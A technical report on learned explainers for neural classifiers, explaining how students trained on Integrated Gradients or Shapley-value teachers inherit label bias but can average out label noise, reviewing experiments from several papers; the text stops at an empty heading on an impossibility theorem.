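# Learned explainers: what they inherit from their teachers, and why test results do not guarantee explanations of unseen inputs

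## Learned explainers, their teachers and the models they explain

A learned explainer is a neural network that predicts, in a single pass, the explanation that a slower method would give for another model's output. Researchers build learned explainers because the standard methods take far more computation than the decisions they explain. A text classifier can label a film review as positive in one pass, but one well-known method for scoring how much each word contributed to that label takes forty passes, and another takes thousands. The extra computation hardly matters for an occasional explanation, but it does when every prediction needs one. Researchers therefore run the slow method once on a large batch of examples and train a second network to imitate its explanations.

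The *target model* is the model whose outputs need explaining. The *teacher* is a slow explanation method whose answers serve as training labels, and the *student* is the network trained to imitate it. The teacher is usually a formula or a sampling procedure with no trainable parts. This strategy is called *amortization*, because the heavy computation is done once, in training, so that each later answer takes little. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version as ordinary regression, in which training moves the student's output for each example towards the teacher's. This approach is still used in *GRAIL* (2026), a method for explaining models of time series, which includes a network that regresses directly on the scores from an exact but slow procedure.

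Some learned explainers train without a teacher, using an objective computed from the target model's outputs. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) presents one for images, partly because explainers supervised by other attribution methods may adopt those methods' biases. Testing whether they adopt these biases requires distinguishing between two comparisons.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

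*Fidelity* is how closely the student's output matches the teacher's. Researchers can measure it directly by running both on the same input and comparing the numbers. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the target model actually computes. There is no known correct explanation to compare against, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. A common test erases the words that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) surveyed such tests and found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness behind them.

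High fidelity is compatible with low faithfulness. If the teacher misdescribes the target model, a student that copies the teacher perfectly misdescribes it too.

*Plausibility*, which is how convincing people find an explanation, differs from both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation convinces the judge but misdescribes the model, that may be the worst outcome.

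The meaning of "fidelity" varies across the literature. Some explanations are themselves small models that can make decisions, such as a decision tree that stands in for a network. Jacovi and Goldberg report that, for these explanations, "fidelity" commonly means how well the explanation mimics the target model's decisions. In this report, it always means how closely a student matches its teacher.

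### Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

Most of the explanations discussed here are *attributions*, which give each input feature a score for how much it contributed to an output. In a text, the features are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attributions formally. For a model $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ and a reference input $x'$ called the *baseline*, an attribution is a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$. The baseline represents the absence of information and is often a black picture for images or a row of blank tokens for text.

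This definition does not specify what "contribution" means, and each method defines it differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions. Two of the methods matter most here because they served as the teachers in the experiments below.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the model's gradient along the way. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes. For feature $i$ the score is

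$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt .$$

The feature scores add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called *completeness*. Sarpong and Commey use the toy model $F = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. At the point $(t,t)$ on the line, the gradient for $x_1$ equals $t$, and the integral of $t$ from 0 to 1 is ½. Each feature gets ½, and the two scores add up to the change in $F$ from 0 to 1. When they move the baseline to $(1,0)$, the model and the prediction stay the same, but the scores become $(0,1)$, since only $x_2$ now differs from the baseline.

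Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a large network, so in practice a sum over $s$ evenly spaced points replaces it:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx \frac{x_i - x'_i}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{s}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} .$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5 per cent. In the toy model with $s = 20$, the sum gives each feature 0.525 instead of the true 0.5, so the total is exactly 5 per cent too high.

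Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The method asks what happens to the output when feature $i$ joins a set $S$ of features that are already present, with all other features left at the baseline, and it averages the change over all such sets:

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\ldots,d\}\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\Big(f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x_S)\Big) .$$

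Here $d$ is the number of features and $f(x_S)$ is the model's output with only the features in $S$ present. Equivalently, suppose we switch the features on one at a time. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in output when we switch on feature $i$, averaged over all possible orders. For $x_1 x_2$ there are two orders, and the feature switched on second gets the full credit of 1, so each feature averages ½.

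The two methods agree on that example, but they can disagree on others. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) consider the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at the input $(1,3)$ with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally. They call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective", and a student trained on one method will reproduce that method's answer.

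The exact Shapley formula requires the model's output for every subset of features, and $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features, or about a million subsets. For a text of 512 tokens, the number of subsets has 155 digits. Practitioners therefore average over a few random orderings of the features. Each ordering takes one model call per feature.

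This sampling makes the teacher's answer partly random, so two runs on the same text give different scores. Averaging over more orders removes this random error, called *label noise*, but not systematic error, called *label bias*. The 5 per cent overshoot above is an example of label bias, since a second run with the same 20 points gives 0.525 again.

### The 2021 experiments

Concern about energy use motivated *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers* (Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller, 2021). The paper gives the example of a classifier trained on 100,000 examples for ten rounds, which takes a million forward passes and a million backward passes. Integrated Gradients with 20 samples needs a forward and a backward pass for each sample, or 40 passes per explanation, so 50,000 explanations use as many passes as the training did. Shapley sampling with 20 orders over 512 tokens needs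 20 × 512 = 10,240 passes per explanation, so it matches the training total after about 195 explanations.

Measured times show the same pattern. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) used Shapley sampling at 25 orders to explain restaurant reviews, which took about 184 seconds per review on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The paper's student took less than 50 milliseconds.

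Schwarzenberg and colleagues call their students Empirical Explainers, and they define a good one by an objective with two parts. Let $E_f$ be the teacher applied to target model $f$, and $e_\theta$ the student with parameters $\theta$. The best student minimizes

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left[\alpha\, D\big(E_f(x), e_\theta(x)\big) + \beta\,\frac{\lVert e_\theta(x)\rVert}{\lVert E_f(x)\rVert}\right], \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1 .$$

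$D$ measures how far apart the two attributions are, from 0 for identical ones up to 1. The double bars denote the amount of computation, measured in energy, operations or model passes. $\alpha$ weights inaccuracy and $\beta$ weights computation. At $\alpha = 1$ computation is ignored, and the teacher is the best possible explainer. Below 1 computation also matters, and even an $\alpha$ close to 1 can favour the student. For example, a student that needs one pass to the teacher's 40 and has a $D$ of 0.02 beats the teacher under this objective until $\alpha$ rises to about 0.98.

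The objective served only as a framework. In the experiments, the team fixed the compute by design at one pass through a network about the size of the target model, and trained for accuracy alone. The loss was the mean squared error between the teacher's and student's scores for each token.

They trained four students, one for each of four classifiers built on pretrained language models: BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and a small version of ELECTRA. The classifiers judged whether film reviews were positive (the IMDB dataset), whether one sentence entails or contradicts another (SNLI), what topic a news item belongs to (AG News), and whether two sentences are paraphrases (PAWS). All four performed well, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) between 0.90 and 0.94. Each student began as a copy of its classifier's fine-tuned encoder, the part that turns text into numbers, with a new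 output layer that gives one score per token position. The student therefore starts with much of the classifier already in place, but when it explains a prediction, it takes only the text as input and doesn't call the classifier.

A low squared error means little without a baseline. The team chose what they considered the strongest alternative for saving energy, running the teacher itself with fewer samples. They ran it with every number of samples from 1 to one less than the full number, and compared each result with the full-sample scores. The crossing point is the number of samples at which the teacher's scores become closer to the full-sample scores than the student's are.

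| Target model and dataset | Teacher | Training labels | Samples the teacher needs to beat the student | Teacher's time on the test set | Student's time on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | Integrated Gradients, 20 samples | about 25,000 | more than 5 | 7 h 17 min | 7 min 14 s |
| XLNet, SNLI | Shapley sampling, 20 orders | about 100,000 | more than 10 | 48 h 22 min | 2 min 5 s |
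| RoBERTa, AG News | Integrated Gradients, 25 samples | 108,000 | 18 | over 2 h 15 min | 3 min 16 s |
| ELECTRA, PAWS | Shapley sampling, 20 orders | about 50,000 | still behind at 19 | over 18 h | 2 min 19 s |

On IMDB the advantage is modest. A little over ten passes of Integrated Gradients already do better than the student, though the error at that point is marginal by the authors' account. On SNLI it is large. For a text of 100 tokens the teacher needs 11 orders, or 1,100 passes, to overtake a student that needs one. (The paper gives this ratio as 0.9 per cent; one in 1,100 is 0.09 per cent.)

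The full-sample scores on PAWS are themselves a noisy estimate, which may explain why a run with 19 orders doesn't come as close to the 20-order scores as one would expect. If each run drew its orders afresh, a 19-order run is about as noisy as the scores it is compared with. A student that has averaged out the noise over 50,000 training texts can then come closer to those scores than the 19-order run does, without reproducing any one set of scores exactly.

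Every accuracy figure here measures fidelity. The team ran no erasure test or other check of the students against the target models. Squared error is also a coarse measure of fidelity, because most people read an attribution to see which words mattered most, and a low error does not guarantee a similar ranking. Yang and colleagues ran KernelSHAP, a faster estimator of Shapley values, with 25 samples and different random seeds. The runs differed by a mean squared error that rounds to 0.00, but their word rankings had a correlation of only 0.04.

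The times in the table come with caveats, most of them stated in the paper. The students processed texts in batches while the teachers processed them one at a time, and for two of the datasets the teacher and the student ran on different hardware. The appendix gives 25 samples for the IMDB timing, but the main text gives 20. None of this could fully explain the difference in speed, which is sixtyfold on IMDB and nearly 1,400-fold on SNLI.

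Producing the student's training labels takes far more compute than training the student. The main text counts only the training time, seven hours at most, and finds that the student soon makes up for it. The appendix reports that labelling took over 600 GPU hours of Shapley sampling for SNLI and over 126 for PAWS. Each label is an explanation computed by the teacher, so a student trained on 100,000 labels saves no compute until its users have asked for more than 100,000 explanations. That makes it worthwhile for a busy service but not for a research group auditing a few hundred decisions. Fewer labels may be enough, since Yang and colleagues report high accuracy from as few as 5,000 training texts.

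### "Tormented" and "running"

Schwarzenberg and colleagues printed some individual explanations, which show details that averages hide. In one IMDB review that the classifier labelled positive, Integrated Gradients gave little weight to "favorites" and "irritated", although they look like obvious signs of praise and complaint. The student followed the teacher and put its weight on the phrase "It's overall pretty good". The researchers call this surprisingly accurate, and it shows that the student had learned more than a list of positive and negative words.

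The student's explanations went wrong in two other examples. In one, a fond review of an Errol Flynn western says Flynn was always tormented at not being taken seriously. The classifier labelled the review positive, and the teacher did not highlight "tormented". The student gave the word a strongly negative score, as if it counted against the film.

The other case comes from SNLI. The first sentence describes a girl in a wool hat who is running and leaning over an object while another person sits on the ground. The second is "A boy runs into a wall". The classifier labeled the pair a contradiction. The teacher scored "running" as evidence for that label, but the student scored it as evidence against, so the student got even the sign wrong.

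The authors suspect that the students had learned general expectations, which they call global priors, and that these sometimes outweigh the specific input. The people who wrote contradictions for SNLI sometimes just changed the verb, for example from "surfing" to "sunbathing". A verb that appears in both sentences may therefore be statistically associated with entailment. A student that had learned this association would mark "running" as evidence against contradiction, regardless of how the classifier had processed this particular pair. A global prior could also explain the result for "tormented", a word that is rarely a sign of a positive film review.

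They label the account speculative, and two examples cannot confirm it. It fits the design, though, because the student gets the text but no information about how the target model processed it. They propose also giving the student the target model's gradient, which would require one more pass. In *Efficient XAI Techniques*, Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe the same trade-off in amortized explainers generally. These networks learn the overall distribution of explanations instead of concentrating on a single case, and may be less accurate as a result.

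All of these tests were in-domain: the test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, and the same was true of the other three datasets. The experiments therefore did not measure performance under *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs an explainer receives in use and those used to train and test it. Schwarzenberg and colleagues point this out and recommend studying it. They add that collecting more training data would be easy, because the teacher explains whatever the classifier decided and nobody has to supply correct answers.

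### The paper's three claims

Before reporting any results, the paper states that an Empirical Explainer is not a new explanation method and does not replace the teacher in every situation.

The teachers, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, were designed to satisfy stated axioms such as completeness, while their students learn from data. One claim is that the evidence and guarantees for the students' faithfulness to the target model are therefore empirical, with the teacher's own faithfulness as their upper bound.

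Another claim is that "there is generally no exact guarantee" of how accurately the student models the teacher on new data. "Guarantee" is ambiguous here, because it can mean two things. A *worst-case guarantee* is a proven statement that holds for every input in a stated set. A *statistical guarantee* is a proven statement about the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, for which something holds.

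The paper describes learned explainers as unsuitable for "critical cases in which explanations must have guaranteed properties". It does not list the properties. They could include completeness, or the requirement that the highlighted features form a *sufficient reason*, a set of features whose present values fix the model's output whatever values the other features take. For critical cases, the paper rules out every value of $\alpha$ except 1, the setting at which the best explainer is the teacher itself.

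## In what sense a teacher's faithfulness limits its student's

Schwarzenberg and colleagues describe the teacher's faithfulness as an upper bound on the evidence and guarantees for the student's faithfulness. This claim has at least three readings. The *ceiling* reading, that the student's explanation of an input is never more faithful than the teacher's, is false. The *inheritance* reading, that a student which perfectly imitates its teacher also reproduces the teacher's systematic errors, has a short proof. The *evidence* reading, that researchers have no stronger grounds for trusting the student than for trusting the teacher, holds unless they test the student directly against the target model.

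### Imitation errors can help or hurt

Suppose that for each input $x$ there is an attribution $a(x)$ that describes the target model correctly. For Shapley values, the natural stand-in is the exact value of the formula, which sampling only approximates. (Whether exact Shapley values are themselves faithful is a separate question.) Let $t(x)$ be the teacher's attribution and $s(x)$ the student's. No side of a triangle is longer than the other two together, so

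$$\Big|\,\lVert t-a\rVert-\lVert s-t\rVert\,\Big|\;\le\;\lVert s-a\rVert\;\le\;\lVert t-a\rVert+\lVert s-t\rVert .$$

Here $\lVert t-a\rVert$ is the teacher's error, $\lVert s-t\rVert$ is the imitation error and $\lVert s-a\rVert$ is the student's error. The teacher's error and the imitation error add up on the right-hand side and partly cancel on the left.

Suppose the correct scores for a model's two features are $(0.6, 0.2)$ and a teacher gives $(0.4, 0.4)$. One student gives $(0.5, 0.3)$ and another gives $(0.3, 0.5)$. Both differ from the teacher by 0.1 on each feature, so they have the same fidelity. But the first student's error is half the teacher's, while the second's is 1.5 times the teacher's.

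A teacher's faithfulness is therefore not a ceiling on its student's, since a student does better than its teacher whenever its imitation error points far enough towards the correct scores. But if the imitation error is more than twice the teacher's error, the student is certainly worse, because the left-hand side then exceeds the teacher's error.

If the teacher always gives the same answer for the same input, an imitation error brings the student closer to the correct scores only by luck, because nothing in the training pushes it towards them. But many teachers give answers that vary randomly for the same input, and their students can regularly do better than the labels they were trained on.

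### Label bias stays and label noise averages out

Covert and colleagues derive a bound that separates the two kinds of label error. Let $\tilde a(x)$ be the result of one run of the teacher and $\bar a(x)$ the average over infinitely many runs. The label bias $B$ and the label noise $N$ are

$$B=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar a(x)-a(x)\rVert^2,\qquad N=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde a(x)-\bar a(x)\rVert^2 ,$$

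where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over inputs and over runs of the teacher. Researchers can measure the observed loss $\tilde L=\mathbb{E}\lVert s(x)-\tilde a(x)\rVert^2$, which compares the student with noisy labels. They would like to know the true error $L=\mathbb{E}\lVert s(x)-a(x)\rVert^2$.

The difference between the student and a label has two parts: the student's distance from the teacher's average, and the random error of that one run. When we square the difference and average it, the cross term vanishes, because the random error averages to zero on every input. What remains is

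$$\tilde L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s(x)-\bar a(x)\rVert^2+N .$$

This step requires labels that the student did not train on, since a network can memorize the noise in its training labels. Subtracting $N$ gives the student's squared distance from the teacher's average. The triangle inequality also holds for root-mean-square distances, so

$$\Big(\sqrt{\tilde L-N}-\sqrt{B}\Big)^2\;\le\;L\;\le\;\Big(\sqrt{\tilde L-N}+\sqrt{B}\Big)^2 .$$

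In the example with two features, let $(0.4, 0.4)$ be the teacher's average answer. The bias is then $0.2^2+0.2^2=0.08$. Suppose the noise is 0.18 and the observed loss is 0.20. The student's squared distance from the teacher's average is then $0.20-0.18=0.02$, and its true error lies between 0.02 and 0.18. The errors of the students at $(0.5, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0.5)$ are the two ends of this range.

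A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would reduce the observed loss to the noise level of 0.18, but its true error would be 0.08, equal to the teacher's bias. In this sense the student inherits the bias, and a larger network or more labels from the same teacher will not remove it. If the bias is zero, a student whose loss reaches the noise level has learned the exact scores without being trained on any.

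"The teacher" can mean the method averaged over many runs, or the one run that is practical for a user. A single run has an expected error of $B+N=0.26$, so even the worse of the two students is more accurate than one run. A student can beat a single run systematically, but it can beat the long-run average only if its imitation error happens to bring it closer to the correct explanation.

The averaging works even when each training input has just one label, because similar inputs tend to have similar attributions and the network fits all of them with one set of parameters. If a label is too high for one review and too low for a similar one, the two errors largely cancel. A systematic error shifts both labels in the same direction, so the network learns it as if it were part of the correct answer. For example, a perfect student of the 20-point Integrated Gradients sum would reproduce its 5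 per cent overshoot on the toy model $x_1x_2$.

Researchers can estimate the noise by running the teacher twice on the same inputs, because the average squared difference between two independent runs is $2N$. Rerunning the teacher cannot reveal its bias, because every run shares it.

For a linear student trained by stochastic gradient descent, Covert and colleagues prove a bound on how far the loss can be above the noise level after $T$ steps. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/(T+1)$ and grows with the noise, so noisier labels require more training but lead to the same answer. They expect something similar for neural networks, but warn that very high noise could make the method ineffective and that it is hard to know in advance how much labelling a given accuracy will take.

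### Students that are more accurate than their labels

The same paper tests the prediction on ImageNette, a collection of photographs from ten classes. The target model divides each photograph into a 14-by-14 grid, so there are 196 patches to score. The main teacher was KernelSHAP, which runs the model on random subsets of the patches and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. The noisiest labels came from only 512 subsets per photograph. To get scores close to exact, the team ran KernelSHAP on a million subsets per photograph, which took too much computation to do for more than 100 photographs.

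The students' scores were closer to these near-exact scores than their training labels were, at every noise level the team tried. A student trained on labels computed from 512 subsets had about the same squared error as KernelSHAP with 20,000 subsets. Across label qualities, the students matched KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 subsets.

Fifty rounds of training the student took only about as much compute per photograph as 183 extra subsets. The team compared KernelSHAP at 2,440 subsets with a student trained on labels from 2,257, so that both used the same total compute. The student had lower error for datasets of 250 to 10,000 photographs, and for most dataset sizes it also had lower error on photographs it had not trained on.

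The break-even calculation for the 2021 students treated every training label as an explanation that somebody could have used. These results change that calculation, because a 512-subset label is too noisy to use as an explanation. A student trained on such labels produces much better explanations than the labels, so training it can be worthwhile even if nobody ever needs an explanation of a new photograph.

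Covert and colleagues found the same effect in *data valuation*, which scores each training example by how much it improves a model's accuracy. The score is a Shapley value with training examples in place of features, and each sample used to estimate it requires training a model on a random part of the data. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, labels estimated from five samples per image had a correlation of 0.58 with near-exact scores, while the student's predictions had a correlation of 0.81. The student was nearly as accurate on images outside its training set, though these came from the same collection. The size of the dataset matters because noise can only cancel across many examples. In two experiments on tabular data, the benefit was small with 250 examples and grew steadily up to 10,000.

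Another test, which did not depend on the exact scores, checked whether mislabelled images received low values. The team gave 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images a wrong class label and measured the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled image scored below a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. This was 78 per cent for the five-sample labels, 94 per cent for estimates from 100 samples, and 98 per cent for the student trained on the five-sample labels. The researchers doubt that noise reduction is the only cause. The five-sample labels came from simple classifiers working on another network's features, but the student was given the raw images and may have learned a more general notion of a valuable example. If so, it departed from its teacher's average in a helpful direction, like the student at $(0.5, 0.3)$.

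Noisy labels are also a problem in newer work on *training data attribution*, which traces a model's behaviour on one input back to individual training examples. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) trains a model called AirRep to predict how well a language model will do on an example after fine-tuning on a given set of texts. The noise comes from randomness in fine-tuning, and the training objective gives uncertain labels less weight.

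*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a method that learns how much weight to give each group of a model's parameters when computing attributions. To test its robustness, the researchers added random noise to the attribution scores during learning. For one image classifier and one attribution method, the results hardly changed until the noise was ten times the scores' normal spread, and the advantage over the unweighted method began to fade only beyond thirty times. The noise was independent and averaged to zero, which is the kind the bound predicts will cancel, so the experiment did not test the effect of systematic error.

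### A teacher with low error and high bias

One teacher in the ImageNette experiments, SGD-Shapley, estimates Shapley values by gradient descent. Earlier research had found that it is biased, meaning that its average estimate differs noticeably from the exact value. Covert and colleagues report that its labels often had the lowest squared error of the three teachers they tried. But the students trained on those labels did worse than the labels on all four measures: squared error, two kinds of correlation, and how often the scores had the right sign.

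Choosing the teacher with the most accurate individual runs would have been a mistake. The error of a single run is $B+N$, where $B$ comes from bias and $N$ from noise, and a student can remove only $N$. With enough labels, a noisy teacher with no bias is therefore a better choice than a precise one with a bias.

Bias alone can't explain the failure, although the paper attributes it to bias. A student that perfectly learns a biased teacher's average has a squared error of $B$, which is at most its labels' error of $B+N$. A student with a larger error than its labels must therefore also have failed to learn that average. Perhaps SGD-Shapley's bias varies between photographs in a way that is hard to predict, but the paper does not investigate this.

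Biased labels can even be better than unbiased ones for a user who only wants to know which patches mattered most. The team also tried Banzhaf values, which resemble Shapley values but give every subset of features the same weight. The students had a lower squared error than their labels but ranked the patches less accurately. A few photographs had much larger scores than the rest, so a student could get a low squared error by predicting those well and predicting scores near zero for the others. The team then rescaled every label to the same length. This biased the labels, because the length of a noisy label is itself partly noise. The students now ranked the patches better than their labels did, though their squared error was higher.

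### The PAWS result reconsidered

Noise averaging may also be why the PAWS student came closer to the 20-order Shapley scores than a 19-order run did, and a short calculation shows how large the effect would be. Suppose that a score computed from a single random order has variance $\sigma^2$. The 20-order scores then have variance $\sigma^2/20$, and a fresh 19-order run has variance $\sigma^2/19$. The expected squared difference between them is

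$$\sigma^2\left(\tfrac{1}{19}+\tfrac{1}{20}\right)\approx 0.103\,\sigma^2 .$$

A student that has learned the teacher's average exactly differs from the 20-order scores only by the noise in those scores, which is $\sigma^2/20=0.05\,\sigma^2$, or about half as much. An imperfect student still does better as long as its squared distance from the teacher's average is below $\sigma^2/19$.

This explanation only works if the 19-order run used fresh orders. Schwarzenberg and colleagues do not say whether it did, but their result strongly suggests so. If the shorter run had reused 19 of the 20 orders, its expected squared difference from the longer run would have been only $\sigma^2(\tfrac{1}{19}-\tfrac{1}{20})=\sigma^2/380$, and even a perfect student's would have been 19 times as large. By the same arithmetic, about half of the orders or more must have been fresh for the student to be closer to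 the longer run than the shorter run was.

If all the runs were independent, the crossing points from 2021 also show how close the students came to the exact Shapley values. The SNLI student was about as accurate as an estimate from ten orders, and the PAWS student was at least as accurate as one from 19. Neither figure means that a student explained its classifier better than exact Shapley values would. Any systematic error in the method, such as one caused by replacing words with blank tokens, would remain in the student's explanations.

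### Testing students against the target model

Most of the comparisons so far measure how close a student's scores come to the exact values that its teacher estimates. Situ, Zukerman and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Explain*, tested students directly against the target model. They used six teachers and three text classifiers, for news topics, film reviews (the SST dataset) and grammaticality. They considered the teachers' precise scores too erratic to imitate, so the students learned either the ranking of the words or one of five grades from "high negative" to "high positive". The students also received the target model's predicted class.

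In one test, the researchers showed the target model only the words that an explanation had picked out and counted how often its prediction stayed the same. On the film reviews, the words KernelSHAP picked preserved the prediction less often than randomly chosen words did, in 34 per cent of cases against 37 in the ranking version and 23 per cent against 46 in the grading version. The words picked by students trained on KernelSHAP's explanations preserved it in 70 per cent of cases in both versions.

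A masking test gave a similar result. It measured how far the model's confidence fell, in log-odds, after the researchers removed the words marked as supporting the prediction. The drop was 0.22 for KernelSHAP's words, 2.81 for the student's and 1.93 for words chosen at random.

This is the clearest counterexample to the ceiling reading, because the test uses the target model, not the exact Shapley values. Situ and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP's 1,000 samples per review were too few, and that the student could draw on the samples for the whole training set. That would again be noise averaging. The student was also given the predicted class, which may have helped. A general list of positive and negative words would do well in these tests, regardless of how the classifier had processed a particular review.

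Students of better teachers were sometimes slightly less faithful than their teachers. In the ranking version, the words picked by occlusion, which removes a word and records the change in output, preserved the news classifier's prediction in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 89 per cent for the student's words. In the masking test, no student was significantly worse than its teacher.

The researchers also built a classifier whose correct explanations they roughly knew. They took film reviews in which people had marked the words that justified the verdict, and trained the classifier to answer "neutral" when those words were missing. In positive reviews, occlusion found 42 per cent of the marked words and its student found 92 per cent. The student seems to have found more mainly by highlighting more words, since only 10 per cent of the words it highlighted were marked ones, compared with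 9 per cent for occlusion.

### Stability is not faithfulness

Situ and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, present stability as an advantage of learned explainers, but the two groups define it differently. Situ and colleagues call an explainer stable if it highlights the same words in similar texts. They measured how much the words highlighted in each text overlapped with those highlighted in its three nearest neighbours. In the ranking version on news, LIME, a teacher that fits a simple model around each input, had an overlap score of 8.2, compared with 12.4 for its student and 6.2 for random choice. Most of the other students were also more stable than their teachers.

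For one pair of news items, the student's explanations were both more stable and more faithful than the teacher's. Both items were about Microsoft, and the classifier was at least 98 per cent confident that each belonged under science and technology. Both contained the words "Windows" and "Microsoft". The teacher highlighted "Windows" in one item and "Microsoft" in the other, while the student highlighted both words in each. Removing the teacher's words lowered the classifier's confidence to 14 and 66 per cent, and removing the student's lowered it to below 1 per cent in both cases.

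Stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, because an explainer that always highlighted the same words would be perfectly stable whatever the target model did. The global priors that Schwarzenberg and colleagues suspected of causing the error on "tormented" would also make a student's explanations more alike.

Yang and colleagues studied how much explanations change with the random seed. The word rankings from two KernelSHAP runs on a restaurant review had a correlation of only 0.16 with 200 samples, and 8,000 samples raised it only to 0.63. Their student, once trained, always gives the same explanation for the same text, but its training is still random. When the team retrained it on the same data with a different seed, the two students' rankings had a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for two runs of the teacher, Shapley sampling with 25 orders. Users won't notice this randomness,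 because a student repeats the same error every time, whereas someone who doubts a KernelSHAP explanation can run it again and see whether it changes.

That student also shows that averaging out noise doesn't always make a student better than its teacher. On the restaurant reviews, its rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with the teacher's, about the same as Shapley sampling with three orders. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with fewer available labels, the correlation was 0.42, which Shapley sampling can nearly match with two orders. When the researchers masked the highest-ranked words and measured the classifier's loss of accuracy, the student did better than KernelSHAP with 200 samples but worse than its teacher. The labels were already fairly precise, so there was less noise to remove, and the imitation error outweighed the gain.

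A few more runs of the target model can correct some of the student's errors. Yang and colleagues started from the student's scores and combined them with new Shapley samples for the text in question. On restaurant reviews, two new orders raised the correlation to 0.64, compared with 0.52 for two orders without the student. With five orders, the correlations were 0.71 with the student and 0.69 without it. The new samples can capture the effects of words that the student missed, for example because they were rare in its training data.

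### When the evidence has to pass through the teacher

If researchers measure only fidelity, they can judge the student's faithfulness only through what they know about the teacher's. Suppose they have good reason to think the teacher's error is at most 0.3, and they measure an imitation error of 0.1. By the triangle inequality, they can conclude only that the student's error is at most 0.4. The student may be better than the teacher, but they have no evidence that it is. The evidence reading therefore applies in full to the four students from 2021, which Schwarzenberg and colleagues compared only with their teachers.

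Testing a student directly removes this limit, and the result can count for or against the student. The 70 per cent that Situ and colleagues measured is evidence for their student, and its KernelSHAP teacher never had such evidence. The masking test by Yang and colleagues counts against their student, and the teacher's better result in the same test does not offset this.

Yang and colleagues also used explanations to adapt a classifier trained on MNLI to a dataset of paraphrases. The adapted classifier reached 68.0 per cent accuracy with features built from their student's explanations, and 67.4 per cent with features from KernelSHAP at 2,000 samples, which takes more computation. This is weak evidence against the claim that a student cannot be more faithful than its teacher, because KernelSHAP was not the student's teacher. The explanations also made little difference to the task, since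 a baseline that gave every word the same score reached 67.3 per cent.

Direct tests can themselves be noisy and biased. In training data attribution, the usual test is to retrain the model on different subsets of the data and check whether the attributions predicted the results. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) corrects this test for the randomness of training and for the bias from using a limited number of subsets. Without such corrections, a low score may reflect errors in the test rather than in the attributions.

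## How faithful the teachers are, and which of their properties a student keeps

A student that averages out its teacher's noise approaches the exact Integrated Gradients or Shapley scores. The usual argument that these scores describe the target model correctly rests on axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution should have. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they found every experimental test they could think of ambiguous. If changing the top-ranked pixels barely affects the prediction, the attribution may be wrong, the model may be misbehaving, or the altered picture may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

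### The axioms

Five axioms come up repeatedly:

- *Completeness* (efficiency, in the Shapley literature): the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline.
- *Dummy*: a feature that the model ignores on every input gets a score of zero.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping two features never changes the output, they get equal scores whenever their values are equal and their baselines are equal.
- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
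- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output on every input get the same scores, however differently they are built.

These axioms rule out some simple methods. For example, the function $1-\max(0,\,1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Its gradient at $x=2$ is zero, so an attribution that used only the gradient would give $x$ a score of 0. But moving $x$ from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, so completeness requires a score of 1.

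*Path methods* add up the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients, which uses the straight line, is the only path method that always preserves symmetry. Shapley values average over many paths, one for each order of the features, and satisfy the same axioms. When the two methods disagree about $\min(x_1,x_2)$, the axioms therefore don't determine which is right.

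*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes the purpose of axioms as ensuring that a method "accurately tracks feature contribution". That is a demanding goal. Completeness fixes only the total of the scores, while symmetry and linearity only relate scores to one another. Dummy ties a single score to the model's behaviour, but only for features that the model never uses. None of the five axioms implies that raising a feature with a positive score would raise the output, although people often read scores that way.

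### The impossibility theorem

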